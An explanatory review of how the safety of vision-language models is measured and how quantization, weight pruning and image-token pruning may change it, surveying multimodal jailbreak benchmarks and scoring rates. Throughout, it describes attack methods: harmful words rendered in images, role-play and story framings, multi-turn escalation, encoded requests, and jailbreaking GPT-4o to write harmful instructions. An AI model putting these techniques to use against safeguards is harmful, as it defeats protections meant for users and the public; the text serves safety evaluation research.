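# Measuring harmful outputs in vision-language models and comparing compressed versions

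## Vision-language models, compression and safety tests

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about screenshots. Developers usually train them to decline harmful requests, and researchers check the result with safety benchmarks, which are collections of harmful requests made of text and images. The researchers count how often a model gives a harmful response. Many users run a compressed variant of a model, which needs less memory or less computation than the original, called the baseline model. Researchers have tested compressed variants on the same benchmarks to find out whether they are less safe, but their results so far disagree.

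### How a VLM takes in an image

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, in that order. The language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each represented as a long list of numbers (a vector). The vision encoder likewise divides a picture into a grid of patches and outputs one vector per patch. One widely used encoder, CLIP ViT-L at 336 pixels, produces 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens per picture (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *LLaVA-Mini*).

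The connector converts these vectors from the encoder's format into the format of the language model's text tokens. LLaVA, an open VLM family from 2023, needs only a simple connector. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, write it as H = ZW, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is a trained matrix, and H holds the resulting image tokens. The language model then receives the image and text tokens in one sequence and predicts the response one token at a time.

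At each layer of the language model, attention gives a token a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues measured these weights in several LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024. Text tokens drew heavily on image tokens in the early layers. In the deeper layers, more than 80% of the attention went to the user's instruction, whose tokens by then contained the relevant information from the image. When the researchers removed all image tokens from an early group of layers, LLaVA-1.5 lost its visual understanding, but removing them from the last layers had little effect. Much of the work on reducing the computation VLMs need relies on this pattern.

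The order in which developers assemble a VLM also matters for safety. For many open VLMs, developers start with a language model whose safety training used only text, then attach the encoder and connector. A harmful request written inside a picture therefore reaches the language model as image tokens, which its safety training did not include. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (multimodal large language models, here another name for VLMs), Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that the connector never matches images to text perfectly. The image tokens that match worst, they suggest, fall outside anything the language model met in training, so its behaviour on them is hard to predict.

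To check this, Gu and colleagues took items with the harmful request written in the image and dropped those where the model failed when given the same request as plain text. Among the remaining items, the image tokens were closer to the text tokens when the model responded safely than when it failed. This is a correlation, and the distance measure relies on the model's attention scores, which they treat as a proxy.

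Elluru and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from model behaviour. When they paired a harmful image with a neutral question, LLaVA-v1.6-13B (a 2024 model) typically described the picture instead of declining, and they infer that safety training in current VLMs is "predominantly text-triggered". The inference is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because describing a picture of a weapon may harm no one. A model could give such a description and still decline a truly harmful request in an image.

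### Quantization

The first reason to compress a model is to save memory. GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 GB at the usual 16 bits each. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the 192 GB of a single high-end B200 processor. Phones and office machines have far less. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers only text models, gives reasons for running models locally, chiefly privacy, lower delay and control over one's own data.

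Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Some versions do the same to the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for each input. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so every weight has to move to one of 16 levels. INT4, the plainest scheme, spaces the levels evenly. The rule in Lin and colleagues is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and the maximum runs over a small group of weights with a common step Δ. Suppose the largest weight in a group, by size, is −0.8. At four bits the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. A weight of 0.13 becomes 0.1, and a weight of 0.7 stays where it is. Some implementations, including the one that Elluru and colleagues use, add an offset so that the 16 levels stretch from the smallest weight in the group to the largest.

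NF4 spaces its levels unevenly, closer together near zero and further apart towards the ends, so that about the same number of weights round to each level. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) designed it this way in *QLoRA* because trained weights cluster near zero in roughly a normal distribution. The procedure divides each block of 64 weights by the block's largest absolute value and rounds each result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1. In the group above, 0.13 becomes 0.1625 after the division. The nearest level is 0.1609, which converts back to a weight of about 0.129, much closer than the INT4 result. The error is larger for the weight of 0.7, which becomes 0.875, rounds to 1 and converts back to 0.8. Before each multiplication, the software converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers, so the model computes in the old precision with slightly altered weights.

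AWQ and GPTQ aim to limit the damage from rounding, and both rely on a calibration set, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model beforehand. Lin and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the weights, those that multiply large inputs, matter far more than the rest. AWQ scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged apart from the rounding error. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.13 becomes 0.26, rounds to 0.3 and acts as 0.15, so the error falls from 0.03 to 0.02. Larger factors eventually increase the overall error, because they can raise the group's maximum and therefore the rounding step for all the other weights.

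GPTQ instead spreads the rounding error across weights that it has not yet rounded (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022). It rounds a layer's weights column by column and after each step adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to the original. For example, if two weights, 0.13 and 0.24, always receive equal inputs, only their sum of 0.37 affects the output. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, an error of 0.07. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.1, adds the missing 0.03 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.27 to 0.3. The sum is then 0.4, an error of 0.03.

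The phrase "quantized VLM" doesn't specify which parts of the model were quantized. In a test on OpenFlamingo-9B, a VLM from 2023, Lin and colleagues quantized only the language model because it holds most of the weights. In their study of model internals, Elluru and colleagues compressed the encoder and connector. These two kinds of variant may respond differently to a harmful picture.

### Weight pruning

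Weight pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. The obvious candidates are the smallest weights, but a small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small one. Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scores each weight as

score = |weight| × ‖input‖,

where ‖input‖ is the overall size (the norm) of that input across a calibration set. If one weight is 0.1 and its input has norm 20, the score is 2. If its neighbour is 0.5 and has an input of norm 1, the score is 0.5. Wanda removes the second weight, although it is five times as large as the first.

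Wanda compares each weight only with the others that feed the same output, so at 50% sparsity every output loses half of its incoming weights. The remaining weights keep their exact values, with no retraining. Sun and colleagues took the input norms from 128 sequences of general web text, so they judged which weights were unimportant using ordinary prose, not harmful requests or pictures. Researchers who apply Wanda to a VLM have to choose their own calibration data.

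### Fewer image tokens

The language model in a VLM has to process image tokens as well as text. A short question may take twenty tokens and the picture beside it 576. Visual token pruning discards some of the image tokens during inference, while the model is responding, without changing the model's weights. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, describe the general scheme, which is to score every image token and keep only the highest-scoring ones. At a pruning rate of 75%, 144 of the 576 tokens remain.

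Methods differ in how they score image tokens and when they prune them. Vision-centric selection uses only the picture and keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from other image tokens. Text-guided selection keeps the tokens most relevant to the user's words. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What is on the poster?", a text-guided method would tend to keep the patches that show the poster and drop the sky. Some methods prune before the language model starts, while others prune at a chosen layer inside it, after the text tokens have already taken in some information from the image.

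Query-based compression merges all the image tokens into a few new ones. LLaVA-Mini, the model of Zhang and colleagues, merges them into one. A learned query, a vector whose values are set during training, assigns a weight to each of the 576 image tokens, and their weighted average becomes the one token passed to the language model. With three tokens and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result would be mostly the first token, with small contributions from the other two. Before the language model runs, an extra module also lets the text tokens take in information from all 576 image tokens. "One token" therefore somewhat overstates the compression, because the text tokens carry some of the image information too.

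None of this works on an existing VLM without training. Zhang and colleagues trained the connector first, and then the connector, the compression module, the extra module and the language model together. Query-based compression thus compares two models with different training histories, and a difference in safety between them could come from the training as easily as from the compression. The other methods can start from any finished model:

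| Kind of compression | Weights | When it acts | New training | Effect on text-only requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT4, NF4, AWQ, GPTQ) | Slightly different values | Once, before use | No | Yes |
| Weight pruning (Wanda) | A share becomes zero | Once, before use | No | Yes |
| Visual token pruning | Same as in the baseline model | Afresh for every image | No | None |
| Query-based compression | Those of a newly trained model | For every image | Yes | Possible, through the training |

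The last column implies that a safety test without images cannot measure the effects of visual token pruning, because there are no image tokens to discard.

### The basic safety test

Nearly every comparison of a baseline model with a compressed variant follows the same procedure. Researchers give both models a fixed set of harmful prompts, each consisting of text, an image or both. A judge then labels each response. The judge can be a rule that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a classifier, or another language model with written instructions. Elluru and colleagues, for example, used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether each response was a refusal and whether it was coherent text. The result for each model is the percentage of prompts that led to a response with a given label.

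A difference in the percentage of harmful responses between a baseline model and its compressed variant doesn't by itself show what has changed. Suppose the judge finds that the baseline responds harmfully to 60 of 100 prompts and the variant to 50. The variant may refuse more readily. It may no longer be able to read the text in the images, and so respond to requests it never properly received. It may produce garbled text that the judge counts as refusals. The judge may also have mislabelled a few responses, or a different set of 100 prompts might have shown no gap. Only the first explanation would be a reason to call the variant safer.

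Wang and colleagues argue that compression can weaken safety, because most visual token pruning removes harmless background and concentrates the model's attention on the harmful part of the image. Gu and colleagues argue that compression can improve safety if it removes the image tokens that match the text worst. Elluru and colleagues argue that scoring can distort comparisons of compressed models, because a judge that ignores coherence will count incoherent text as a safe refusal.

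## How multimodal safety benchmarks are built

A safety test can reveal only the weaknesses that its prompts trigger. The harmful part of a request may be in the typed text, in the picture, or only in the combination of the two, and a model that responds safely in one case may fail in another. MM-SafetyBench, from 2023, is the natural starting point because later researchers have copied its procedure and reused its questions.

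### From question to image in MM-SafetyBench

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from 13 scenarios that OpenAI and Meta restricted in their usage policies. Eight are plainly harmful, including illegal activity, fraud, hate speech and malware. Two are political, and three concern legal, financial and health advice. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to write questions that it could not answer under the policy. They removed questions that repeated others in meaning, then put the rest to GPT-4 and discarded any that it answered precisely. This left 1,680 questions, with between 44 (malware) and 167 (financial advice) per scenario.

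The filter defines a harmful question partly by whether GPT-4, a 2023 model, refused to answer it, so questions that GPT-4 was overcautious about stayed in the benchmark. Three engineers also did a manual review, but Liu and colleagues used it mainly to check how well GPT-4 judges responses.

The researchers next identified each question's key phrase, the part that makes it unsafe. In a harmless question such as "List the steps for building a birdhouse", the equivalent would be "birdhouse". They turned each phrase into three images. The first is a picture of the thing, made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The second is typographic, with the phrase in black letters on a white background. The third stacks the generated picture above the typographic one.

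Last, they replaced the key phrase in each question with a neutral expression and added a sentence telling the model to look for the missing words in the image. The birdhouse question would become a request for the steps to build "this product", paired with an image containing the word "birdhouse". With three images for each of the 1,680 questions, the benchmark has 5,040 items.

Liu and colleagues also ran the original questions without any image. They report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds that the model complied. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, with the scenarios averaged in two groups:

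| ASR (%) | Text only | Generated picture | Typographic image | Both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight harmful scenarios | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Five political and professional scenarios | 88.4 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| All 13 scenarios | 41.0 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

On the eight harmful scenarios, typographic images raised the ASR almost fivefold, while generated pictures added only about five percentage points. On the other five, LLaVA-1.5 already failed on 88% of the text-only questions. A safe response in those scenarios had to avoid political opinions, or include a disclaimer and a risk warning with any professional advice, and the model seldom did either. These five scenarios contain 708 of the 1,680 questions (42%). A compressed version of such a model could hardly do worse on them, so an average over all 13 scenarios would understate any loss of safety on the other eight.

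The text-only column is an imperfect control because the wording of the question changed along with the image. A smaller experiment in the same paper kept the text fixed. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 each of 300 harmful questions twice, once with a relevant picture from a web search and once with an unrelated picture. With unrelated pictures, the ASR was about 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. Relevant pictures raised it considerably, so the content of the picture mattered, at least for this model.

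### Moving the harm between text and image

In a typographic item from MM-SafetyBench, the typed text contains the task and the image contains its object. FigStep (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) puts the entire harmful instruction in the image, so the typed text can be harmless. Its dataset covers ten risk categories and uses only this format, so it specifically tests whether a model will refuse a request that it has to read from a picture.

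JailBreakV-28K, by Luo, Ma and colleagues (2024), pairs images with text jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. The set has 28,000 items in 16 scenarios. When the text contains the whole request, the model can comply without using the image, so these items mainly test whether an attack on the language model still works after developers add a vision encoder.

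VLGuard includes both harmful and harmless inputs and scores them separately. To build it, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*) took images from research datasets on private photographs, hateful memes, political memes, dangerous objects and bad advertisements. GPT-4 with vision then classified each image as harmful or harmless. It wrote one instruction for each harmful image and two for each harmless image, one safe and one unsafe. The dataset has four categories (privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech), divided into nine subcategories.

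The VLGuard test set has 442 unsafe images, each with one instruction, and 558 safe images, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. These 1,558 items form three subsets. Safe images with safe instructions measure helpfulness, safe images with unsafe instructions test whether the model refuses a harmful request in the text, and unsafe images test whether it recognises harm in the picture. If a compressed variant did worse only on the unsafe images, that would be a reason to suspect the encoder, the connector or the loss of image tokens.

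The safe and the unsafe instruction share an image, so the image alone can't explain a difference between them. But GPT-4 wrote them as two separate instructions, which may also differ in length, subject and difficulty. They are therefore not a matched benign pair, in which a harmful and a harmless item differ only in what makes one of them harmful.

MSSBench (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a strict match. It has 1,960 request-image pairs, half with a safe scene and half with an unsafe one. The request is innocent, and only the scene can make it dangerous. For example, a question about how to practise handstands is harmless beside a photograph of a gym mat but risky beside one of a balcony railing. A model that ignored the picture would give the same response to both and get one wrong. VLMSafe-420, which Elluru and colleagues built for their compression experiments, also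 uses matched benign pairs.

### Real memes and longer conversations

Most of these benchmarks rely on images that people rarely send to a VLM. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses memes from public research datasets. Its benchmark, MemeSafetyBench, has 50,430 items, some with harmful instructions and some with harmless ones.

GPT-4o mini sorted the memes into ten categories and extracted keywords from each meme. GPT-4o then wrote an instruction for every type of task in the meme's category. It usually refused to write harmful instructions, so the researchers used jailbreak techniques on it too. GPT-4o also checked whether each instruction matched the definition of its task, and an algorithm removed near-duplicates. Because GPT-4o was checking its own instructions, it may have missed some of the mistakes it made when writing them.

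Lee and colleagues ran every instruction under three conditions: without the meme, with the meme, and after a first turn in which the model described the meme. They measured the harmful-response rate, the share of responses that a classifier labels harmful. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, the rate on harmful instructions was 18% without the meme and 51% with it. The rate fell to 31% when the model described the meme first. The meme raised the rate in all 14 models in their main results.

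The instruction stayed the same, so the increase comes from adding the meme. But the control condition had no image, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the meme's meaning from the effect of having any picture in the prompt.

*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers longer conversations. The researchers assembled 2,000 harmful queries with images, partly from MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV-28K and two other datasets. Three commercial models expanded each query into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns, keeping the underlying query and image the same. This produced 8,000 dialogues, or 10,000 items including the original queries. The dialogues use four methods of attack, one of which starts with harmless topics and introduces the harmful request later. The researchers edited generated dialogues that contained refusals by hand to preserve the risk.

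Reviewers for SafeMT read 200 dialogues of each length and found that 84.6% were reasonable and still carried a potential risk. If the sample is representative, about 1,200 of the 8,000 dialogues don't test what they should, and a harmless response to one of them isn't evidence that a model is safe. These dialogues affect a baseline model and its compressed variant alike, but they make any true difference between the two harder to detect.

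### One request, many attacks

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the requests fixed and varies the attack. The researchers created the requests in much the same way as those in MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4o wrote the harmful texts, and another model replaced it when its output was unsatisfactory. A language model extracted the key words, and an image generator produced a picture of them. The requests cover 9 risk domains and 50 categories, and each is a question, a command or a statement. The procedure is automated apart from the choice of topics, and the researchers describe no human review of the finished items.

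They also don't give the total number of requests. Most of the rates they report are multiples of 1/1,500, which would fit ten requests for each combination of category and prompt type.

The toolbox contains 13 attacks that convert such requests into test items, including FigStep and the MM-SafetyBench method. Applying different attacks to the same requests shows how much a safety score depends on the attack. GPT-5 was safer than DeepSeek-VL2 under FigStep (ASR of 4.2% versus 44.5%) but less safe under MML, which hides the request in encoded form and has the model decode it (15.3% versus 0.3%).

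The effect of prompt type is less clear. Jia and colleagues report in the main text that commands succeed most often, but in the caption of the corresponding figure they report that questions do.

### Varying one factor at a time

In most benchmarks, an item's wording, picture and format all change together from one request to the next. If a model fails on a story with a typographic image about fraud, researchers can't tell whether the story, the image or the topic was responsible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, separated these influences by combining every value of four factors:

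- **Intent (272 values):** the harmful aim, from 9 domains such as cyber abuse, economic harm and violence.
- **Framing (6 values):** academic analysis, a system role, a story, code, a structure to complete, or a supposed safety purpose.
- **Picture (5 values):** a danger, a work scene, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorization document.
- **Carrier (2 values):** instructions typed as text or rendered inside an image.

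They write an item as

x(h, t, v, c) = (L(h, t, c), V(h, v)),

where h is the intent, t the framing, v the type of picture and c the carrier. L produces the instruction and V the accompanying picture. V doesn't depend on t, so the picture stays the same when the framing changes. Each intent appears in 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 items, and the whole benchmark has 272 × 60 = 16,320. The researchers ran all of them on 16 models and collected 261,120 responses.

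To measure the effect of the story framing, for example, researchers can compare the 2,720 items that use it with the 2,720 that use the academic framing. Both groups contain the same intents, types of picture and carriers in the same proportions, so a gap between their results can come only from the framing, errors by the judge or chance.

The intents came from older benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, and from the safety policies of AI companies. A text-similarity model flagged pairs of similar intents, and the researchers removed near-duplicates by hand. They also filtered the generated pictures for relevance, quality and legibility. They checked the response labels from their judge, GPT-5, against labels from human experts.

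Framing could change a model's ASR greatly. InternVL3-8B, an open model from 2025, had an ASR of 0.07% with the system-role framing and 88.4% with the story framing. For GPT-5, the most and least effective framings differed by 8.8 points. Changing the type of picture changed a model's ASR by at most 11.3 points, and usually by less than 9.

Wang and colleagues also ran items with no image and with images unrelated to the request, a kind of control that the meme comparison lacks. The average ASR was 34.8% without an image, 35.5% with a nature photograph and 37.0% with a blank image. Relevant images raised it to between 43.2% and 47.7%, with the highest rate for the authorization document. Most of the increase therefore came from what the image showed. The ranking doesn't hold for every model, as Gemini 3 Flash complied least often when the image was an authorization document.

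The results for the carrier seem to contradict MM-SafetyBench. In MMJailBench, instructions inside an image had a lower ASR than typed ones, 40.6% against 50.7%. Several differences between the tests could explain this. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, while most of the models in MMJailBench appeared in 2025 or later and may have had more safety training on images. MM-SafetyBench compared its typographic items with direct questions, whereas the typed instructions in MMJailBench already have a jailbreak framing and a relevant picture, so moving them into an image can add less to the ASR. The effect also ranges from less than 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

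A full run is expensive, so Wang and colleagues also drew a smaller set of 1,500 items with the same mix of factors. On average, ASR on the smaller set was within 0.1 points of ASR on the full set, but the largest discrepancy was 3.5 points. If the smaller set is used to compare a baseline model with a compressed variant, a difference of that size may come from the choice of items rather than the compression.

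The main designs compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Built by | Size and risk categories | Where the harm is | What stays fixed, and what varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Liu and colleagues | 5,040 items, 13 scenarios | Task in the text, object in the image | Same question, three kinds of image |
| FigStep | Gong and colleagues | 10 categories | Written in the image | Same format, different instructions |
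| JailBreakV-28K | Luo and colleagues | 28,000 items, 16 scenarios | Often complete in the text | Jailbreak texts with added images |
| VLGuard (test set) | Zong and colleagues | 1,558 items, 4 categories | Text in one subset, image in another | Same safe image, two instructions |
| MSSBench | Zhou and colleagues | 1,960 pairs, half of them safe | Only in the combination | Same request, safe or unsafe scene |
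| MemeSafetyBench | Lee and colleagues | 50,430 items, 10 categories | Text, with a related meme | Same instruction, with or without the meme |
| SafeMT | Zhu and colleagues | 10,000 items, 17 scenarios | Spread over a dialogue | Same query and image, different lengths |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | Jia and colleagues | 9 domains, 50 categories | Depends on the attack | Same request, 13 attacks |
| MMJailBench | Wang and colleagues | 16,320 items, 9 domains | Text or image | Any three factors fixed, the fourth varied |

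These benchmarks are only partly independent of each other. SafeMT contains questions from MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, MMJailBench takes some of its intents from the same sources, and GPT-4 or a closely related model wrote much of the rest. If a compressed variant does well on several of them, the results may agree partly because the benchmarks share material.

### When the text gives the harm away

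Some benchmark items pair an image with text that already reveals the harm, so a model can refuse them without using the image. An example is a photograph of a weapon beside a typed request for instructions on building one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this fault visual safety information leakage and built VLSBench, a benchmark whose questions don't mention what is risky in the image, to avoid it. They used leakage to explain why, in earlier work, safety training on text alone did about as well on multimodal benchmarks as training on pairs of images and text. If the text is enough to recognise the harm, a model can do well on these benchmarks without learning anything about images.

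The meme experiment suggests how common the problem is. When Lee and colleagues ran the harmful instructions without the memes, 12 of the 14 models refused at least half of them, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused 90%. Models can only recognize these requests as harmful if the text alone shows it. MMJailBench provides similar evidence, since its average ASR without any image was about three quarters of the highest ASR with one.

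A picture can affect the response despite leakage. The memes raised every model's harmful-response rate even though the instructions were complete without them. Such items can therefore measure how much a picture weakens a refusal that the text would otherwise trigger, but not whether a model recognises harm in the picture itself.

Leakage matters most in tests of visual token pruning, which leaves the typed text untouched. On a leaky item, the baseline and pruned models may both refuse because of the text, and researchers could wrongly conclude that pruning does not weaken refusals of requests inside images. Leaky items are still a reasonable test of a quantized or weight-pruned language model.

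Researchers can check for leakage by running the typed part of each item without the image. If the refusal rate hardly changes, the text was enough to trigger the refusals. The text-only condition in MM-SafetyBench is a different test, because it puts the key phrase back into the question. The rewritten questions omit that phrase and should leak much less. In VLGuard, the unsafe instructions paired with safe images contain the harm by design, so their score needs to stay separate from the score for unsafe images. The instructions for unsafe images may also leak to some degree, because GPT-4 saw each image when it wrote the instruction and could have named the harm.

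### When the model cannot read the item

Hiding the harm in the picture creates the opposite problem, because a model that misreads the picture can look safe.

Liu and colleagues found this in several models from 2023. Some misread the words in the image. Others described the image instead of following the instruction, or gave irrelevant responses. The researchers therefore also measured the refusal rate, the share of responses that decline the request. IDEFICS, one of the 12 models they tested, had a low ASR mainly because it wrote irrelevant text. None of the 12 combined a low ASR with a high refusal rate, as a model that understood the requests and declined them would have.

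Their generated pictures probably have a similar fault. On malware questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B had an ASR of 32% with text only and 11% with a generated picture. A type of malicious software is hard to show in a picture, and the rewritten question no longer names it. According to Liu and colleagues' description, the rewritten question even refers to a phrase in the image, although a generated picture need not contain any words. The model may therefore not have had enough information to identify the request. With the typographic version of the same questions, the ASR was 59%.

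OmniSafeBench-MM has a more extreme case. LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 0.7% with MML, the attack that requires decoding, while GPT-5 had 15.3%. LLaVA-1.5 is a 2023 model with little safety training, so its ASR is probably low because it can't decode the request. Jia and colleagues also score how closely each response addresses the user's request, from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-VL2, the other model that seemed almost immune to MML, averaged 1.2 on that attack. With FigStep, where it only had to read ordinary text, it averaged 3.7 and complied far more often.

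In MMJailBench, the judge separately flags responses that show the model misunderstood the task. It did so for 4.14% of items with instructions inside an image and 0.37% of items with typed instructions. When Wang and colleagues excluded these cases, the gap in attack success rate between the two formats shrank from 10.1 percentage points to 8.6, so misunderstanding accounted for only a small part of it.

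That is reassuring for full-size models with clearly printed text, but it can't be assumed for a compressed variant, which may have lost the image tokens or the precision it needs to read the same words. Suppose a baseline model misreads 4 of 100 typographic items and complies with half of the remaining 96, for an ASR of 48%. If its compressed variant misreads 30 and complies with half of the remaining 70, its ASR is 35%. The variant appears 13 points safer even though both models comply with half of the requests they read correctly.

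Harmless items in the same format can help distinguish caution from inability, because a model that has trouble reading will fail on those too. MemeSafetyBench includes such items and records how often a model completes the task. With memes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed only 31% of the harmless tasks, although it refused just 2% of them. When the same model fails to carry out a harmful instruction, the reason may well be inability rather than caution. MM-SafetyBench and MMJailBench contain only requests that their authors consider unsafe, so researchers who use them to compare compressed variants need a separate reading test.

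## What a harmful-response rate counts

Researchers can calculate different rates from the same responses, depending on which responses they count and what they divide by. Suppose a VLM receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 50, produces incoherent output for 10, misreads 15 and gives harmful help with 25. The harmful-response rate is 25%. The non-refusal rate, which some studies report as the attack success rate (ASR), is 50%. If the researchers leave out the 15 requests that the model misread, the harmful-response rate is 25/85, or 29.4%.

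A compressed variant of this model might refuse 40 of the same requests, produce incoherent output for 10, misread 30 and give harmful help with 20. It looks safer than the baseline by its harmful-response rate, which is 20%, but less safe by its non-refusal rate, which is 60%. Excluding the misread requests raises its harmful-response rate to 20/70, or 28.6%, and compression then seems to have changed almost nothing.

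### Formulas for the common rates

In these formulas, N is the number of requests in the test. The last column gives the result for the baseline model in the example.

| Rate | Formula | What the letters stand for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | H / N | H: responses that the judge labels harmful | 25% |
| Refusal rate | R / N | R: responses that decline the request | 50% |
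| Non-refusal rate | 1 − R / N | R: as above | 50% |
| Attack success rate | S / N | S: responses that comply with the harmful request | 25% |
| Conditional attack success rate | S / (N − M) | M: requests that the model misread | 29.4% |
| Task completion rate | C / N | C: responses that carry out the instruction | At most 25% |

The harmful-response rate and the ASR are equal here only because every harmful response also does what the user asked. Lee and colleagues point out that a response can contain harmful material and still fail at the task, so for their meme benchmark they report the harmful-response rate, the refusal rate and the task completion rate. They use WildGuard, a classifier built to moderate model responses, to label harm and refusal, and GPT-4o mini to label task completion for both harmful and harmless tasks.

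The two measures can differ widely. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, received harmful instructions with memes, 70.5% of its responses were harmful but only 17.2% completed the task. Lack of ability probably explains much of the gap, since the model also failed at most of the harmless tasks. When it described the meme in an earlier turn, its harmful-response rate fell to 43.7%, while its completion rate barely changed (16.6%). For LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 2023, the extra turn lowered the harmful-response rate from 69.1% to 60.5% but raised the completion rate from 45.8% to 47.2%, so it made that model look safer only by the first measure.

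The completion rate can also be higher than the harmful-response rate. Without memes, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 8.9% of the harmful tasks, but WildGuard classified only 1.9% of its responses as harmful. The model may have written harmless versions of what the user wanted, or one of the two judges may have been wrong.

The rate also depends on which instructions N includes. The models almost never gave harmful responses to the harmless instructions in MemeSafetyBench, so counting these together with the harmful ones would lower the rate without making any model safer. Lee and colleagues report results for the harmless instructions separately.

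Studies also differ in what they count as a success. MM-SafetyBench (Liu et al.) counts any response that engages with the malicious request and treats irrelevant responses as safe. MMJailBench (Wang et al.) uses GPT-5 to score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and counts only scores of 4 or 5. Warnings and general discussion of the topic do not count. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5, which was also the judge, to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. With this cut-off, the ASR would stay the same if compression turned every 5 into a 4, but it could fall sharply if compression turned every 4 into a 3, even though the responses had changed fairly little.

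The conditional ASR comes from the same benchmark, where a request counts as misread if the model gets the words in the image wrong, misinterprets the intent or gives an irrelevant response. Some incoherent output might therefore also fall under M. If the judge put all 10 incoherent responses from the example in M, the rate would be 25/75, or 33.3%.

Conditional rates are also hard to compare between two models, because each rate excludes the requests its model misread, and these differ between models. If a compressed variant mostly misreads long requests, its conditional rate mostly covers short ones, while the baseline's rate covers both. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models only on requests that both read correctly.

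### Responses that neither refuse nor help

The non-refusal rate is cheap to calculate, since a search for phrases such as "I can't help" is enough. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, criticise this shortcut because it counts irrelevant and ambiguous responses as successful attacks. They divide responses into three groups whose shares add up to 1:

refusal rate + instruction non-following rate + ASR = 1.

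Instruction non-following means the response neither declines the request nor engages with it. For example, the model may repeat the prompt or answer a different question. GPT-4o mini labelled every response three times. Each response received the majority label, and people checked unclear cases.

The study's results for Llama 3.2 Vision, a 2024 model, show how much the third group can matter. Across four datasets, the model refused 20% of the requests, failed to follow 76% and complied with 4%. The next table gives the MM-SafetyBench results for all four models in the study, with the non-refusal rate calculated from their refusals. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

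| Model | Refusal | Non-following | Success | Non-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11% | 86% | 3% | 89% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23% | 15% | 63% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28% | 1% | 72% | 72% |
| InternVL2.5 | 26% | 0% | 75% | 74% |

By successful attacks, Llama 3.2 Vision is by far the safest of the four. By the non-refusal rate, it is the least safe.

Even the 89% figure depends on a labelling decision. Ren and colleagues explain that Llama often responded to a prompt as if it were a question about someone's identity and gave a generic refusal. They instruct the judge to label a response as non-following when it fits both that label and refusal. A phrase search would probably have counted many of these responses as refusals. If it had counted all of them, the non-refusal rate would have been 3%.

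Partial refusals, in which the model does part of what the user asked and withholds the rest because of stated concerns, raise a similar question. LLaVA-1.5 complied fully with 48% of the FigStep requests and partially refused another 30%. Ren and colleagues count partial refusals as refusals, but a judge that counted any harmful help as a successful attack could report a rate of up to 78%.

### Toxic language and harmful help

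A more basic choice is whether to measure compliance at all. *VHELM* (2024), a comparison of 22 VLMs in nine areas such as reasoning, bias and safety, used MM-SafetyBench for the safety area. It scored the responses with the Perspective API, a classifier that detects toxic language, instead of asking a judge whether the model had complied. The reported toxic fraction, the share of responses that the classifier marked as toxic, was between 0 and 0.003 for every model listed.

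Studies that count compliance on the same benchmark report much higher rates. For example, Liu and colleagues report 72% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Ren and colleagues report the same rate for Qwen2.5-VL. Part of the gap may come from real differences between the models. VHELM included neither model, and most of the models it did include were commercial, which may have had more safety training.

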